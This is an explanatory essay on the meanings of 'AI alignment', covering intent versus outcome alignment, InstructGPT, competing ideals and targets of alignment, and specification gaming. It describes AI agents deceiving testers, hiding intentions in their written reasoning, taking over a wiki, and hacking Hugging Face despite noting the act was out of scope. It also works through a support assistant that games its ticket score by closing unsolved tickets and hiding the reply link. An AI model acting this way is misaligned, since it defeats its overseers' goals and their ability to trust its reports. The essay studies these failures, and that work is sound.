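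Christiano switched terms in 2017, after an email discussion with several people from MIRI. Bensinger objected to the word "control" and suggested "AI alignment" for what Bostrom calls the second principal-agent problem, the one between a project and its AI. Christiano agreed, although he later thought he had misunderstood what Bensinger intended. He reasoned that if an agent is trying to do what its principal wants, the principal-agent problem seems to be solved. LaCroix's point about unequal information is a reason to doubt this.

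In a 2018 note on terminology, Christiano explained that "the control problem" and "alignment" differ slightly in meaning. The control problem is how to cope with the possibility that an AI's preferences differ from its operator's. Alignment is one approach to that problem, preventing the difference from arising. Putting an AI in a very secure box is therefore a response to the control problem but isn't alignment. He thought researchers had reached a tentative consensus in favour of alignment as the approach.

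The switch changed what Christiano meant by "alignment" as well as the name of his subject. Solving the alignment problem had meant building an AI that shared human values, but in his later usage the AI only has to be trying to do what its operator wants. The date of a post therefore indicates which meaning he intended.

*Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* credits much of the new name's success to the researcher Rohin Shah, who used it for his newsletter in April 2018, and to the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion that took the name that July. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* followed in October 2020.

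Wikipedia's editors made the change in stages. They renamed "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020, according to the same account. They also renamed the main article from "AI Control Problem" to "AI Alignment". This happened in 2020 or later, because an editor wrote that it had happened "last year" in a note that mentions press coverage of alignment papers from Anthropic, a company founded in 2021. The article had its new name by 16 December 2023, the date that *Talk:AI alignment* gives for the merger of another page into it. The same editor thought that, by the time of the note, alignment had progressed from a field of philosophy to technical research with present-day uses.

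### "Trying to do what H wants"

Christiano published his definition on 7 April 2018: an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He described the alignment problem as building powerful AI that meets this condition. People often call this intent alignment, and Christiano pointed out that his definition is much narrower than some others.

He compares such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as she can to do what H wants. She may misunderstand an instruction, fail to see that an action has a bad side effect, or not realise that H would mind. None of this makes her less aligned. Learning everything about H would make her a better assistant, but no more aligned.

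The definition depends on how one reads "what H wants". Suppose A goes to the shop to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, but H really prefers oranges. On what philosophers call the *de dicto* reading, which concerns the description "what H wants", A is trying to do what H wants, because it is aiming at whatever fits that description. On the *de re* reading, which concerns the thing itself, A is not, because it is trying to buy apples and H doesn't want apples. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so the support assistant that cancelled both kettles counts as aligned.

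The assistant could have avoided the mistake by asking, but Christiano treats the decision to ask in the same way. An aligned AI weighs how much the matter means to H, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. It can get this wrong too, for instance by not realizing that H would have welcomed an interruption.

Christiano's definition of alignment leaves out knowledge, competence and containment. An aligned AI will try to work out which action is right, but like a person it may fail, and such moral errors don't count as misalignment. It might even try to build another aligned AI and end up with a misaligned one. A system could therefore satisfy the definition and still cause a disaster. Christiano accepts that a broader definition would be defensible, but he wants some term that separates the problem of motives from problems such as understanding what humans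 want.

Christiano himself calls the definition "extremely imprecise", and both halves of it cause problems. It is unclear what it means for a machine to try. Christiano thinks it would be a mistake to say that an AI is trying to do whatever its training rewarded, because evolution selected humans for reproductive success and yet that isn't what people are trying to achieve. The support assistant that learned to seek thanks is another example. The idea of trying may not apply to very simple systems. An assistant that can't recognise or communicate with H is neither aligned nor misaligned in any useful sense.

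He considers the phrase "what H wants" even more problematic. He counts working out what it means, and how an AI could use it to guide its behaviour, as part of the alignment problem. This blurs the definition's boundary, because alignment still requires deciding what counts as one of H's wishes, even though it doesn't require judging whether those wishes are good.

### Outcome alignment

Arbital's *AI alignment*, an entry in an online reference work to which MIRI's researchers contributed, states the broad meaning most clearly. It defines AI alignment as the overarching topic of how to develop advanced machine intelligences so that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world." The entry treats "advanced" and "good" as placeholders for ideas still under debate. It also counts theoretical work on how quickly an AI might gain abilities as part of alignment, though such work does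 not directly concern an AI's motives. It presents Russell's value alignment problem, matching an AI's preferences to human ones, as the main subproblem.

Arbital compares alignment to aiming a rocket, which is a necessary part of building one. "Control problem" sounds adversarial by comparison, as though people had to wrestle with a rocket already heading the wrong way. Arbital objects to "AI safety" for a different reason. Engineers don't have a separate theory for bridges that stay up, and getting good outcomes should likewise be part of building an AI. Russell made a similar comparison in his reply to Lanier, writing that value alignment is part of AI as containment is part of nuclear fusion research.

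Bensinger calls this broad meaning outcome alignment. He defines alignment research as AI research aimed at making it possible to do ambitious things safely with sufficiently capable AI. His examples show how much this differs from Christiano's definition. He would consider it a central example of alignment research to find a way to make an AI brilliant at nanotechnology but too socially inept to think of deceiving its operators, although this limits the AI's abilities and gives it no new goal. He would also consider it a central example to study how to keep an AI that is known to want people dead too dim to succeed, so that it had to work with people instead, though he isn't optimistic about that approach. He wouldn't necessarily count work on how to cut an AI off from outside networks, because that concerns the AI's surroundings rather than its design.

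This division differs from Bostrom's. He classes both stunting and boxing as capability control, but Bensinger treats stunting the AI's mind as alignment research and isolating the machine as something else. For example, if the company denies the support assistant access to the records, that changes only the assistant's surroundings. If the developer trains the assistant so that it never considers tampering, that would be alignment research in Bensinger's sense, even though the assistant still pursues only a high satisfaction score.

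A critic in the same discussion thought it was sad to use "alignment" for such cases, because the word is so natural for an AI with good intentions. The critic found it odd to call an AI aligned if it longed to murder everyone but couldn't get away with it. Bensinger answered that plenty of political alliances are like that. People who say that Russia and China are aligned are thinking of the two countries' circumstances and capabilities as well as their intentions, and they don't suppose that either country cares about the other as much as about itself. Engineers also call the parts of a machine aligned when they are merely in the right places. Bensinger thought English already had clearer words for good intentions, such as "benevolent" and "well-intentioned".

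These examples show that the broad meaning is legitimate English, but not that it is the safer choice. An alliance of convenience lasts only while conditions hold, and Bostrom's treacherous turn describes what happens when they stop holding. Someone who hears that an AI is aligned will probably want to know whether it would behave the same way with fewer restrictions, and they can't infer that from the broad meaning. In his better argument, Bensinger worries that a neat technical concept such as intent is at best a loose stand-in for what people want, which is for things to turn out well, and that researchers could solve the technical problem but lose sight of that goal.

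He has given up on getting everyone to use the word the same way, and recommends saying "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" whenever the difference matters. *Don't call it AI alignment* quotes a passage in which he calls "AI alignment" a good name for the technical side of getting good outcomes, but an imperfect one because it conflicts with Russell's and Christiano's terms.

Christiano has also used the broad meaning. In *AI alignment topics*, a call for research proposals, he says that by AI alignment he means building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". A system that tried to help and kept failing would not meet that standard, although it could meet his 2018 definition. In a talk he gave while at OpenAI, he again presented alignment as one part of a broader project of making AI go well.

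Later writers have followed both traditions. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, cites Christiano and says that alignment is meant to prevent a difference in preferences by design, while control deals with the consequences if one arises. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, defines his version of the problem as avoiding a loss of control and getting the main benefits of superintelligent AI. Both are outcomes, so his definition is closer to Arbital's.

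### Does a narrow definition rank the research?

When Christiano's definition reappeared on a discussion site later in 2018, Dai objected to it. He agreed that it was useful to separate an AI's motives from its competence, but he did not want "alignment" to refer to the motives alone. People already thought of alignment as the urgent problem, he argued, so whatever the definition left out would seem less important. It left out problems he considered both crucial and urgent, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs. Even when the context made Christiano's meaning clear, using the word that way felt to Dai like agreeing with Christiano's priorities.

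Dai had grounds for this. Christiano had written in his post that broader definitions were less attractive partly because they included many subproblems that were much less urgent. In his reply to Dai, Christiano said that he shouldn't have written this, and that it was bad to use a definition to imply that some research deserved higher or lower priority. He also said it wasn't obvious that alignment should come before the problems Dai had in mind. He granted that the choice of definition was "a bit loaded", because the word already had momentum.

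Despite this concession, Christiano still wanted a separate name for the problem of motives, so that people could discuss it, work on it and compare its importance with that of other problems. He also denied that he had removed anything from the meaning of "alignment". Bensinger had proposed several definitions in the 2017 emails, and as far as Christiano could tell, none included defending people's values against manipulation.

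They also disagreed about history. Dai, citing Arbital, thought MIRI had used the broad meaning first and that it should therefore take precedence. Christiano replied that Soares and Fallenstein's "reliably pursues beneficial goals" was basically the same as his own definition, that the rocket comparison was about pointing an AI in the right direction, and that essentially all of MIRI's work fitted the narrow meaning. The last claim is doubtful if the definition is read literally. Taylor and colleagues included research on limiting the damage from a machine with the wrong objective, and that research can succeed without changing what the machine is trying to do. Christiano's reading of the rocket comparison is more convincing, since aiming a rocket is much more like giving an AI the right goal than like forecasting how fast AI will improve.

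Dai worried that people would take the word in the wrong sense. If someone wrote that they were cautiously optimistic about Christiano's work on alignment, a reader who knew MIRI's definition might conclude that the whole problem of getting good outcomes was easier than the writer believed. Dai suggested keeping "AI alignment" for the broad problem and calling the narrow one "AI motivation". Christiano argued that when people split a word in two, the meaning most of them already use should keep the old name, and he proposed "beneficial AI" for the broad problem. Dai was willing to accept that if everyone switched together.

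### What the operator "wants"

Some of the disagreement was about the word "wants". Dai imagined an operator who misunderstands his own values and asks for something harmful. Dai thought an AI that did as the operator asked would be aligned by Christiano's definition but wouldn't be pursuing a beneficial goal, as MIRI required. Christiano answered that he had always meant "wants" in an idealised sense, closer to what the operator would want if he had taken the important considerations into account. If a friend tries to help you get what you want but doesn't mention a fact that would completely change your mind, people would ordinarily say the friend had made a mistake.

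Dai replied that most readers take "wants" to mean what somebody currently thinks they want, so Christiano should add an adjective. He also thought that, even with the idealised sense of "wants", "reliably pursues beneficial goals" differs from Christiano's definition because it suggests success. In the apples and oranges example, most people would say that an AI that came home with oranges was pursuing H's good more reliably than one that came home with apples, but Christiano's definition treats the two as equally aligned.

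Another question was whether people can be wrong about values because there are moral truths beyond what they want. Suppose a user asks an AI to help him discover his true values by some method. Dai argued that if there are no such truths, the AI need only check that he really wants to use the method. If there are, the method might lead him away from them, and a good AI might have to warn him or refuse. Christiano didn't think this made much difference to the design of an AI. On the idealised reading, a user can be badly wrong about what he wants even if there are no moral truths, so the AI has a reason to warn him either way.

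### Motivation and competence

Shah argued that the narrow definition gives a better way to divide the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. One way to divide it, which Shah calls the definition-optimisation decomposition, is to define the desired behaviour and then find a way to produce it. He took Christiano to be proposing a different division, between getting an AI to try to do what people want and making it competent enough to succeed.

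Under the first division, the fault in the toaster plug case lies in the optimisation, which produced an assistant that looked for thanks even though the manager had defined success properly. Under the second, the fault lies in the assistant's motivation, because it was after the wrong thing. The second division treats the cancelled kettles as a fault in competence, because there the assistant made an honest mistake.

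Shah liked this division because he thought it put the main urgent difficulty into one half. An AI that is trying to help may make mistakes, but it is much less likely to cause something like human extinction. He allowed for exceptions, such as a helpful AI that builds an unaligned successor. The first division leaves hard problems in both halves, because a bad definition can lead to disaster and so can a system that fails to follow a good one.

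Dai accepted the division but not the claim that it separates urgent problems from less urgent ones. An AI with good motives could damage people's values without meaning to. It might give them power faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or offer them pleasures they couldn't resist, as video games and social media already do to some people. While trying to help, it might also produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust.

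Shah thought that a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid drastic, irreversible actions in the meantime. He was less hopeful about protecting people from manipulation, since that would require a very competent AI, but he considered the danger further off. Dai asked how an AI could tell which actions were drastic before it knew what people valued. Almost every action has consequences that nobody can undo, so "reversible" has to mean that people can make up for whatever mattered. An AI only slightly unsure of human values could avoid the doubtful cases, but a very unsure one might not recognise them.

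Christiano's argument for urgency didn't depend on the definition. It had four premises: an AI built with present knowledge might well not be trying to do what people want; the intentions of a sufficiently competent AI would probably shape the future; researchers might not learn how to get those intentions right before they could build such an AI; and somebody might build it anyway. A reader can accept all four and still think Dai's problems are just as pressing, because the premises imply that an AI's motives matter a great deal, but not that good motives would be enough. Shah said he would support using the division without suggesting which half was urgent, though he suspected it was already too late to separate the two ideas.

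## Alignment with users, developers and society

Russell, MIRI and Christiano were mostly thinking about powerful AI systems that nobody had built yet. Since 2022, AI companies have also called existing products "aligned", often meaning that a model does what people ask without inventing facts or causing offence. This use raises the question of whose wishes count, since a product affects its users, its developer and many other people.

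### InstructGPT and its successors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is a different task from following instructions, and it often made up facts, wrote abusive text or ignored what a user had asked for. The paper concludes that such models "are not aligned with their users".

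OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to sample prompts for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which scores each answer. The difference between two scores represents the logarithm of the odds that a contractor would prefer one answer to the other. If one answer scores one point more than another, the predicted chance that the contractor prefers it is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to push GPT-3 towards answers with high scores.

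The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. On tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

InstructGPT also followed harmful instructions. When users told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. This met Ouyang and colleagues' goal that a model act as its user intends, but not their goal that it be helpful, honest and harmless. They didn't resolve this conflict, putting helpfulness first in training but telling the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

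Christiano was one of the paper's co-authors, but the experiment couldn't test his definition of alignment, because ratings of answers don't show what a model is trying to do. It didn't measure outcomes either. At first the contractors also judged whether each answer was potentially harmful, but OpenAI dropped this because it took too much guesswork about how people would use the answers. InstructGPT was therefore "aligned" in the sense that it gave the kind of answers a group of raters liked, which is neither intent alignment nor outcome alignment.

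Ouyang and colleagues reported that most of these raters were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and that they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The raters hadn't written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the users wanted. Their ratings also depended on instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and prompts supplied by its customers, who came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. A customer may also want something that the people who use its product don't, such as keeping them on its platform for as long as possible. Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to train one system that is aligned with everyone's preferences at once.

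OpenAI now uses "misalignment" for several kinds of fault. Its developer page *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that checks whether an agent is "properly interpreting the user's instructions" when it does something consequential, such as transferring sensitive data. The support assistant that cancelled both kettles misinterpreted an instruction, so it would fail this check even though it is aligned by Christiano's definition. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes searching past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood got worse, then asking other models whether ChatGPT had done anything misaligned to cause it.

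Alignment also covers what agents do to outsiders. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents wrote to outside websites, and that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. According to Großmann, the framework counts unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment, even if it causes no harm.

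### Three ideals of alignment

"Aligned" describes a relation between two things, as "parallel" does. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, therefore ask what is being aligned and what it should be aligned to. They find three common ideals, which differ on both points.

Under the ideal of task reliability, an AI is aligned if it does what we want, and misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones. A vision model that describes pictures accurately is aligned in this sense. The aim is for behaviour that developers can measure to match what they intended. Jha and colleagues put InstructGPT in this group. By this standard, a support assistant that misreads an order number is slightly misaligned, so alignment is hard to distinguish from competence.

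Under social judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society. A recommendation system that maximises clicks may do exactly what its developer intended, yet leave its users addicted or polarised. Alignment in this sense means that the system, in the setting where people use it, meets a standard from outside the company.

Jha and colleagues distinguish harm that comes from biased training data from harm that comes from malicious or powerful users. For example, researchers found that facial recognition systems from companies including IBM were racially biased, and IBM had tested such software within the New York police. More representative data might correct the bias, but it would also give the police a better tool, which wouldn't satisfy people who object to police using facial recognition at all.

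The third ideal, takeover avoidance, is about the goals of future systems with general intelligence at or above the human level. An AI waiting to make what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn would be misaligned in this sense. Jha and colleagues' definition is broader than the name suggests, because it counts a model as misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". That would include the support assistant whose goal is to rewrite its satisfaction records, though it poses no threat to humanity.

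### Can fewer hallucinations make a model more dangerous?

Jha and colleagues argue that a realistic change to a model can serve one ideal and set back another. Suppose a developer trains a model to hallucinate (make up facts) less often. This serves social judiciousness, because the model will spread less misinformation. But the training may also make the model more competent, and therefore more dangerous if it has goals that its makers would reject. It might understand its own situation better and deceive its testers more easily in the ways Bostrom described. Someone who mainly fears a takeover might therefore oppose the training unless it came with specific safeguards.

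The weak step in this argument is the inference from fewer made-up facts to greater competence. A developer can also reduce hallucination by teaching a model to say when it is uncertain, which gives it no new facts about its overseers. When Ouyang and colleagues told their models to reply "I have no comment" if uncertain, the models tended to give true but uninformative answers. More capable models don't always hallucinate less, either. Jha and colleagues themselves mention that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had higher hallucination rates than its GPT-4.5. Still, the worry has some basis, because a model that can recognise the limits of its knowledge might plan better than an overconfident one.

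Jha and colleagues make a conceptual argument, which shows only that the two ideals could conflict in this way. They didn't measure whether the effect exists or how large it is, and they suggest that future experiments test how much reducing hallucination increases the abilities a model would need to scheme against people.

Jha and colleagues see another conflict between checking that a system does what people want and checking that it avoids what they don't want. They use D to mean that the system performs an action and W to mean that its developers want it to. They write the first requirement as D → W (everything the system does is wanted) and the second as not-W → not-D (the system does nothing unwanted). The two are logically equivalent, but Jha and colleagues say they differ in testing, because it is easier to check whether a system performs a fixed task than to rule out every way it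 could go wrong.

But the two requirements also differ in logic if we write the first more naturally as W → D, meaning that the system does whatever its developers want. An assistant that never touches a ticket does nothing unwanted, but it does nothing the company wants either.

A model can pass a test in a way that misleads its developers. If they train it so that its written reasoning never looks bad, it will do well when they check that reasoning, but it may have learned to hide its intentions. Jha and colleagues give this as an example of how progress on task reliability could make a takeover more likely.

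### Objections to the trade-off

A critic could say that one broad concept of alignment covers all three ideals, or that people who disagree about them differ only in their values. Jha and colleagues reply that no single ideal can unite conflicting aims, which they compare to "red all over" and "green all over". The comparison is too strong. Nothing can be both colors all over, but a model could be accurate without aiming to take over. A single aim can also have competing parts. Doctors have one concept of health, even though a drug may help a patient's heart and harm her kidneys. Arbital's broad definition, good outcomes in the real world, could likewise include all three ideals, though it wouldn't specify how to weigh them.

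The reply to the point about values is better. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so Jha and colleagues conclude that researchers who put other ideals first must think a takeover implausible, and that the disagreement is therefore about facts. This is probably true of many of them. But someone could think a takeover quite possible and still put present harms first, because those harms are certain or because the victims are already suffering.

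A milder objection is that the ideals conflict only rarely. Jha and colleagues accept that some work, such as filtering dangerous or biased material out of training data, serves several ideals. They answer that even outside evaluations can go wrong if officials test for the wrong thing, for example by checking whether a model can copy itself when the concern is demographic bias. That is a good reason to say which ideal a test serves, but it doesn't show that the ideals conflict, since officials could run both tests. Jha and colleagues also say that anyone who claims the ideals are broadly complementary needs to argue for it. So does anyone who claims that conflicts are common, and a few examples don't show how often they happen.

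Finally, critics might ask for data. Jha and colleagues answer that researchers must distinguish the ideals before they can measure a trade-off between them. They are right about the order, but distinguishing the ideals doesn't show that the trade-off exists.

### Six possible targets

Even when only one person's wishes matter, an AI could be aligned to several things. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values.

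Suppose a customer writes to the support assistant, "My coffee machine has stopped working. Same again, please." Her last order was for the coffee machine and a toaster for her sister. She nearly always pays with the shop's expensive credit plan. The machine is still under a warranty that covers faults but not accidents, and last week she mentioned dropping it in the sink. She has also said her doctor told her to give up coffee.

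An assistant aligned with her literal instructions repeats the whole order, so her sister gets a second toaster. An assistant aligned with her intentions sends one coffee machine to her own address. An assistant aligned with her revealed preferences, meaning the preferences her behaviour shows, does the same but also puts the machine on the credit plan.

Informed preferences are what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. If she knew about the warranty, she might want to claim a free replacement and keep quiet about the sink. An assistant that served her interests, or what is objectively best for her, might suggest not replacing the machine at all. But it shouldn't simply overrule her, because Gabriel counts autonomy as part of well-being. An assistant aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. It would refuse to make the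 false warranty claim, however much she would benefit, and perhaps offer her a paid repair.

Gabriel finds a weakness in each target. Following instructions literally can ruin the person who gives them, as when King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. Intentions can be mistaken or malicious. Revealed preferences are hard to infer, because many different goals fit the same behaviour. The customer may choose credit because she likes to spread payments, because she is short of money, or because its button is the biggest on the page. People also act out of addiction, and people who have had hard lives may learn to want less than they deserve. Informed preferences avoid mistakes of fact, but someone can be rational and well informed and still want to hurt others. Knowing people's interests doesn't settle what to do when something is good for one person and unfair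 to another.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that an AI can still learn about people's values, norms and reasons from their preferences, because people construct their preferences from them. But preferences are only proxies for values and shouldn't themselves be the target of alignment.

Gabriel favours moral principles because they can combine the other targets. For example, an assistant could follow the customer's intentions as long as it didn't cheat anybody. He accepts that this leaves open which principles to use and who should choose them. He mostly considers one person with one agent, whereas *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should also consider the goals and well-being of people other than the user. That question applies to the support assistant because the company that operates it may profit from the credit plan.

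Gabriel also doubts that researchers can solve the technical problem first and choose the values later, as some hope. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise its total reward, which suits moral theories in which the right act is the one that produces the most good. It may suit rights less well, because a right forbids certain acts even when they would increase the total good. The training method could therefore favour some values before anyone has chosen them.

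### Fixing the target beforehand

Großmann goes further and argues that alignment is not well defined. When an AI system does harm, people can nearly always say they never intended it, because they seldom state all their intentions in advance. If every bad outcome counts as proof of misalignment, then misalignment can explain any failure and the explanation can't be disproved. Großmann points out that an aligned system can cause harm by accident and that a misaligned one may cause none. For example, the support assistant whose goal is a high score does no harm while restrictions hold it back.

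He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system would probably have seemed aligned by the standards of the time. If Transformers later severely damaged society, the system would count as misaligned in retrospect under a test based on outcomes. Such a test also has no natural time limit, so the verdict could keep changing.

Großmann therefore wants people to fix the target before they see the outcome. He compares this to the law of negligence, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time. One recent case could meet this standard. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but went ahead. An investigator could call that misaligned without knowing how much damage the attack did.

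This argument rules out judging alignment in hindsight, but it doesn't rule out every definition based on outcomes. Under negligence law, consequences count if a careful person could have foreseen them. Someone who defines alignment by good outcomes could likewise count only the outcomes a well-informed person would have expected when the system went into use.

Großmann also argues that people don't agree on a fixed target for alignment. Human values conflict and change over time, and even a narrow aim requires contested choices. For example, researchers trying to remove gender bias from a language system deleted the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to decide which associations were harmful stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning. Choosing a target takes judgement, but alignment with a chosen target can still be well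 defined, just as "taller" is well defined once a speaker says taller than whom. Großmann accepts that developers can state narrow targets explicitly, such as a list of actions an agent may take. His argument is strongest against people who say "aligned with human values" without being more specific.

In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) propose a way to choose a target despite the disagreement. They argue that neither human intentions nor the formula "helpful, honest and harmless" gives enough guidance to systems that deal with many parties in different settings, and that people usually defend these targets with the wrong kind of reason. They think AI should be aligned with principles that come from a fair process, because these can be justified publicly to the people who have to live with them.

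Großmann finds this proposal more plausible than assuming that one set of values is correct, but he says it shifts the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. He is right, though this shift may still help, because people who disagree about policy often accept the result of the same election. The proposal also meets his requirement that the target be fixed beforehand, as long as the process produces its principles before anyone uses them to judge the system.

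People disagree about what is fair, however. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's earlier work, argues that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. Giving everyone an equal vote on how support assistants handle refunds might be unfair by that standard, because customers who are owed money have a stronger claim than people who are merely curious. In an article that MINT's *Paper in AI & Society* (2025) summarises, the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that none of three existing methods (crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and training on written principles) gives an AI's answers political legitimacy on questions where reasonable people disagree morally.

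Even principles that everyone accepts need interpretation. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites evidence that in a substantial share of the comparisons people make to train models, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. Suppose a fair process decides that support assistants must be honest with customers and protect other people's privacy. A customer then asks why her parcel is late, and the honest answer is that the driver is ill. The principles don't settle how much to tell her, so the assistant has to decide.

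## The specification problem

The specification problem is the difficulty of stating what people want in a form that a machine can act on. Rudner and Toner describe specifying as conveying what the designers want, which can mean either sending a message or getting it across. The narrow use of the term takes the first meaning, so the support assistant's manager has finished once she has written down a correct and complete objective. The broad use takes the second, so she also has to make the assistant adopt that objective.

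Older terms also differ in scope. MIRI's "value specification" is mostly about stating the goal. "Value loading", Bostrom's term in a later chapter of *Superintelligence*, means giving a machine a value that it then pursues. Designers who state a value perfectly but build a machine that doesn't pursue it have specified the value without loading it.

### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did much to establish the broad use. It launched a safety research blog in September 2018, and the first post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, sorted AI safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance, as Vika announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018). Robustness means that a system keeps working when conditions change or somebody attacks it. Assurance means that people can monitor the system, understand it and intervene. CSET later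 used the same three categories.

DeepMind's scheme distinguishes three versions of a system's objective. The ideal specification is what the designers want, the design specification is what they build into the system, and the revealed specification is the objective its behaviour implies. Rudner and Toner illustrate these with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is that it does so within a certain time and breaks nothing. For the design specification, the designers might write a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. They can discover the revealed specification only by watching the robot work.

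The design can fail to match the ideal, as when the manager wants problems solved but scores the assistant on closed tickets. The behaviour can also fail to match the design, as when she rewards checked solutions but the assistant learns to seek thanks. DeepMind's scheme counts both as specification problems, calling the first a design problem and the second an emergent problem.

DeepMind defines the revealed specification as the objective that an observer would infer from the behaviour, but Rudner and Toner define it as the behaviour itself. If the robot clumsily drops the mug while trying to put it down gently, an observer would still infer the right objective, so nothing is wrong with the specification under DeepMind's definition, whereas under Rudner and Toner's the revealed specification has departed from the design. Their definition is simpler to apply, but it makes almost any malfunction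 a specification problem.

### The ticket score in numbers

Suppose the support assistant works 480 minutes a day on a queue that never runs out, and earns one point for each ticket it closes. It can earn 16 points a day by solving customers' problems, which takes 30 minutes each, or 480 points by sending polite letters and closing the tickets unsolved, which takes one minute each.

The manager notices that customers reopen half of the unsolved tickets, so she subtracts a penalty, p, for each reopening. The letters then earn 480 − 240p points, while honest work still earns 16, assuming that nobody reopens a solved ticket. Honest work earns more only if 480 − 240p is less than 16, so p must be greater than 464/240, or about 1.93 points. A penalty of one point per reopening is far too small, because the letters would still earn 240 points.

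| What the assistant does all day | Closed | Reopened | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 30-minute problems | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Sends useless letters | 480 | 240 | 480 | 240 | 0 |
| Solves 5-minute problems | 96 | 0 | 96 | 96 | 96 |

A penalty of 2 barely works. If the assistant made the reply link a little harder to find and the share of reopened tickets fell from 50% to 48%, the letters would earn 480 − 2 × 230.4, or 19.2 points, and would again beat honest work. The penalty depends on customers complaining, and complaints are a proxy for unsolved problems.

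Even a large penalty for reopened tickets would not stop the assistant from choosing easy ones. If it takes five minutes to tell a customer where their parcel is, the assistant can earn 96 points a day answering such questions while the owner of a dangerous toaster waits. The manager could give more points for harder tickets, but somebody would have to measure difficulty, and that measure could be flawed too.

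She would at least notice 480 useless letters fairly quickly. Rudner and Toner worry more about flaws that stay hidden until a system has run for a long time or on a large scale. Amazon, for example, built a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars, and trained it on the résumés of people the company had already hired. The tool learned to favour applicants who resembled past employees, and it marked down résumés containing words such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers took several months to discover this, though it is unclear how much Amazon used the tool.

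### Specification gaming and Goodhart's law

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A student who copies a classmate's homework to get a good mark is gaming the specification, and so is the assistant that sends useless letters. When the objective is a reward, researchers usually call this behaviour reward hacking.

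In one experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. As a step towards this, they rewarded it when the bottom face of the red brick was more than three centimetres above the floor. The robot turned the red brick upside down, which earned the reward and was easier than lifting the brick and placing it on the blue one.

Someone testing only the learning algorithm could call this a success, because the robot found an ingenious way to earn its reward. People admired the same ingenuity in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, when it played a move that surprised human experts and helped it win. But AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, whereas nobody wanted an upside-down brick. A better algorithm can also find a loophole that a weaker one would miss.

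Specification gaming is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his original version, in which a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". They distinguish four ways in which this can happen, and the company could run into all of them:

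- **Regressional:** Choosing the highest score also selects for whatever separates the score from the goal. If the company tries ten versions of the assistant and keeps the one with the most closures, the winner probably owes some of its lead to a run of easy tickets.
- **Extremal:** A relationship that holds at ordinary levels breaks at extreme ones. An assistant that closes 18 tickets a day instead of 16 has probably helped more people, but one that closes 480 has not.
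- **Causal:** The agent changes the score by a route that bypasses the goal, for example by hiding the reply link.
- **Adversarial:** Someone with a different goal exploits the measure. A contractor who earns money for every closure might send in trivial tickets in order to close them.

The manager can reduce the regressional effect by testing each version on more tickets. That won't help with the reply link, because more data would only confirm that hiding it raises the score.

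### A test with a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the difference between what designers want and the objective they give an agent into a formal test. In each test, an agent moves one cell at a time on a small board and learns from a reward, R. The researchers also keep a performance function, R\*, which is hidden from the agent and scores what they actually want. A board poses a specification problem if R and R\* differ, and a robustness problem if they are identical.

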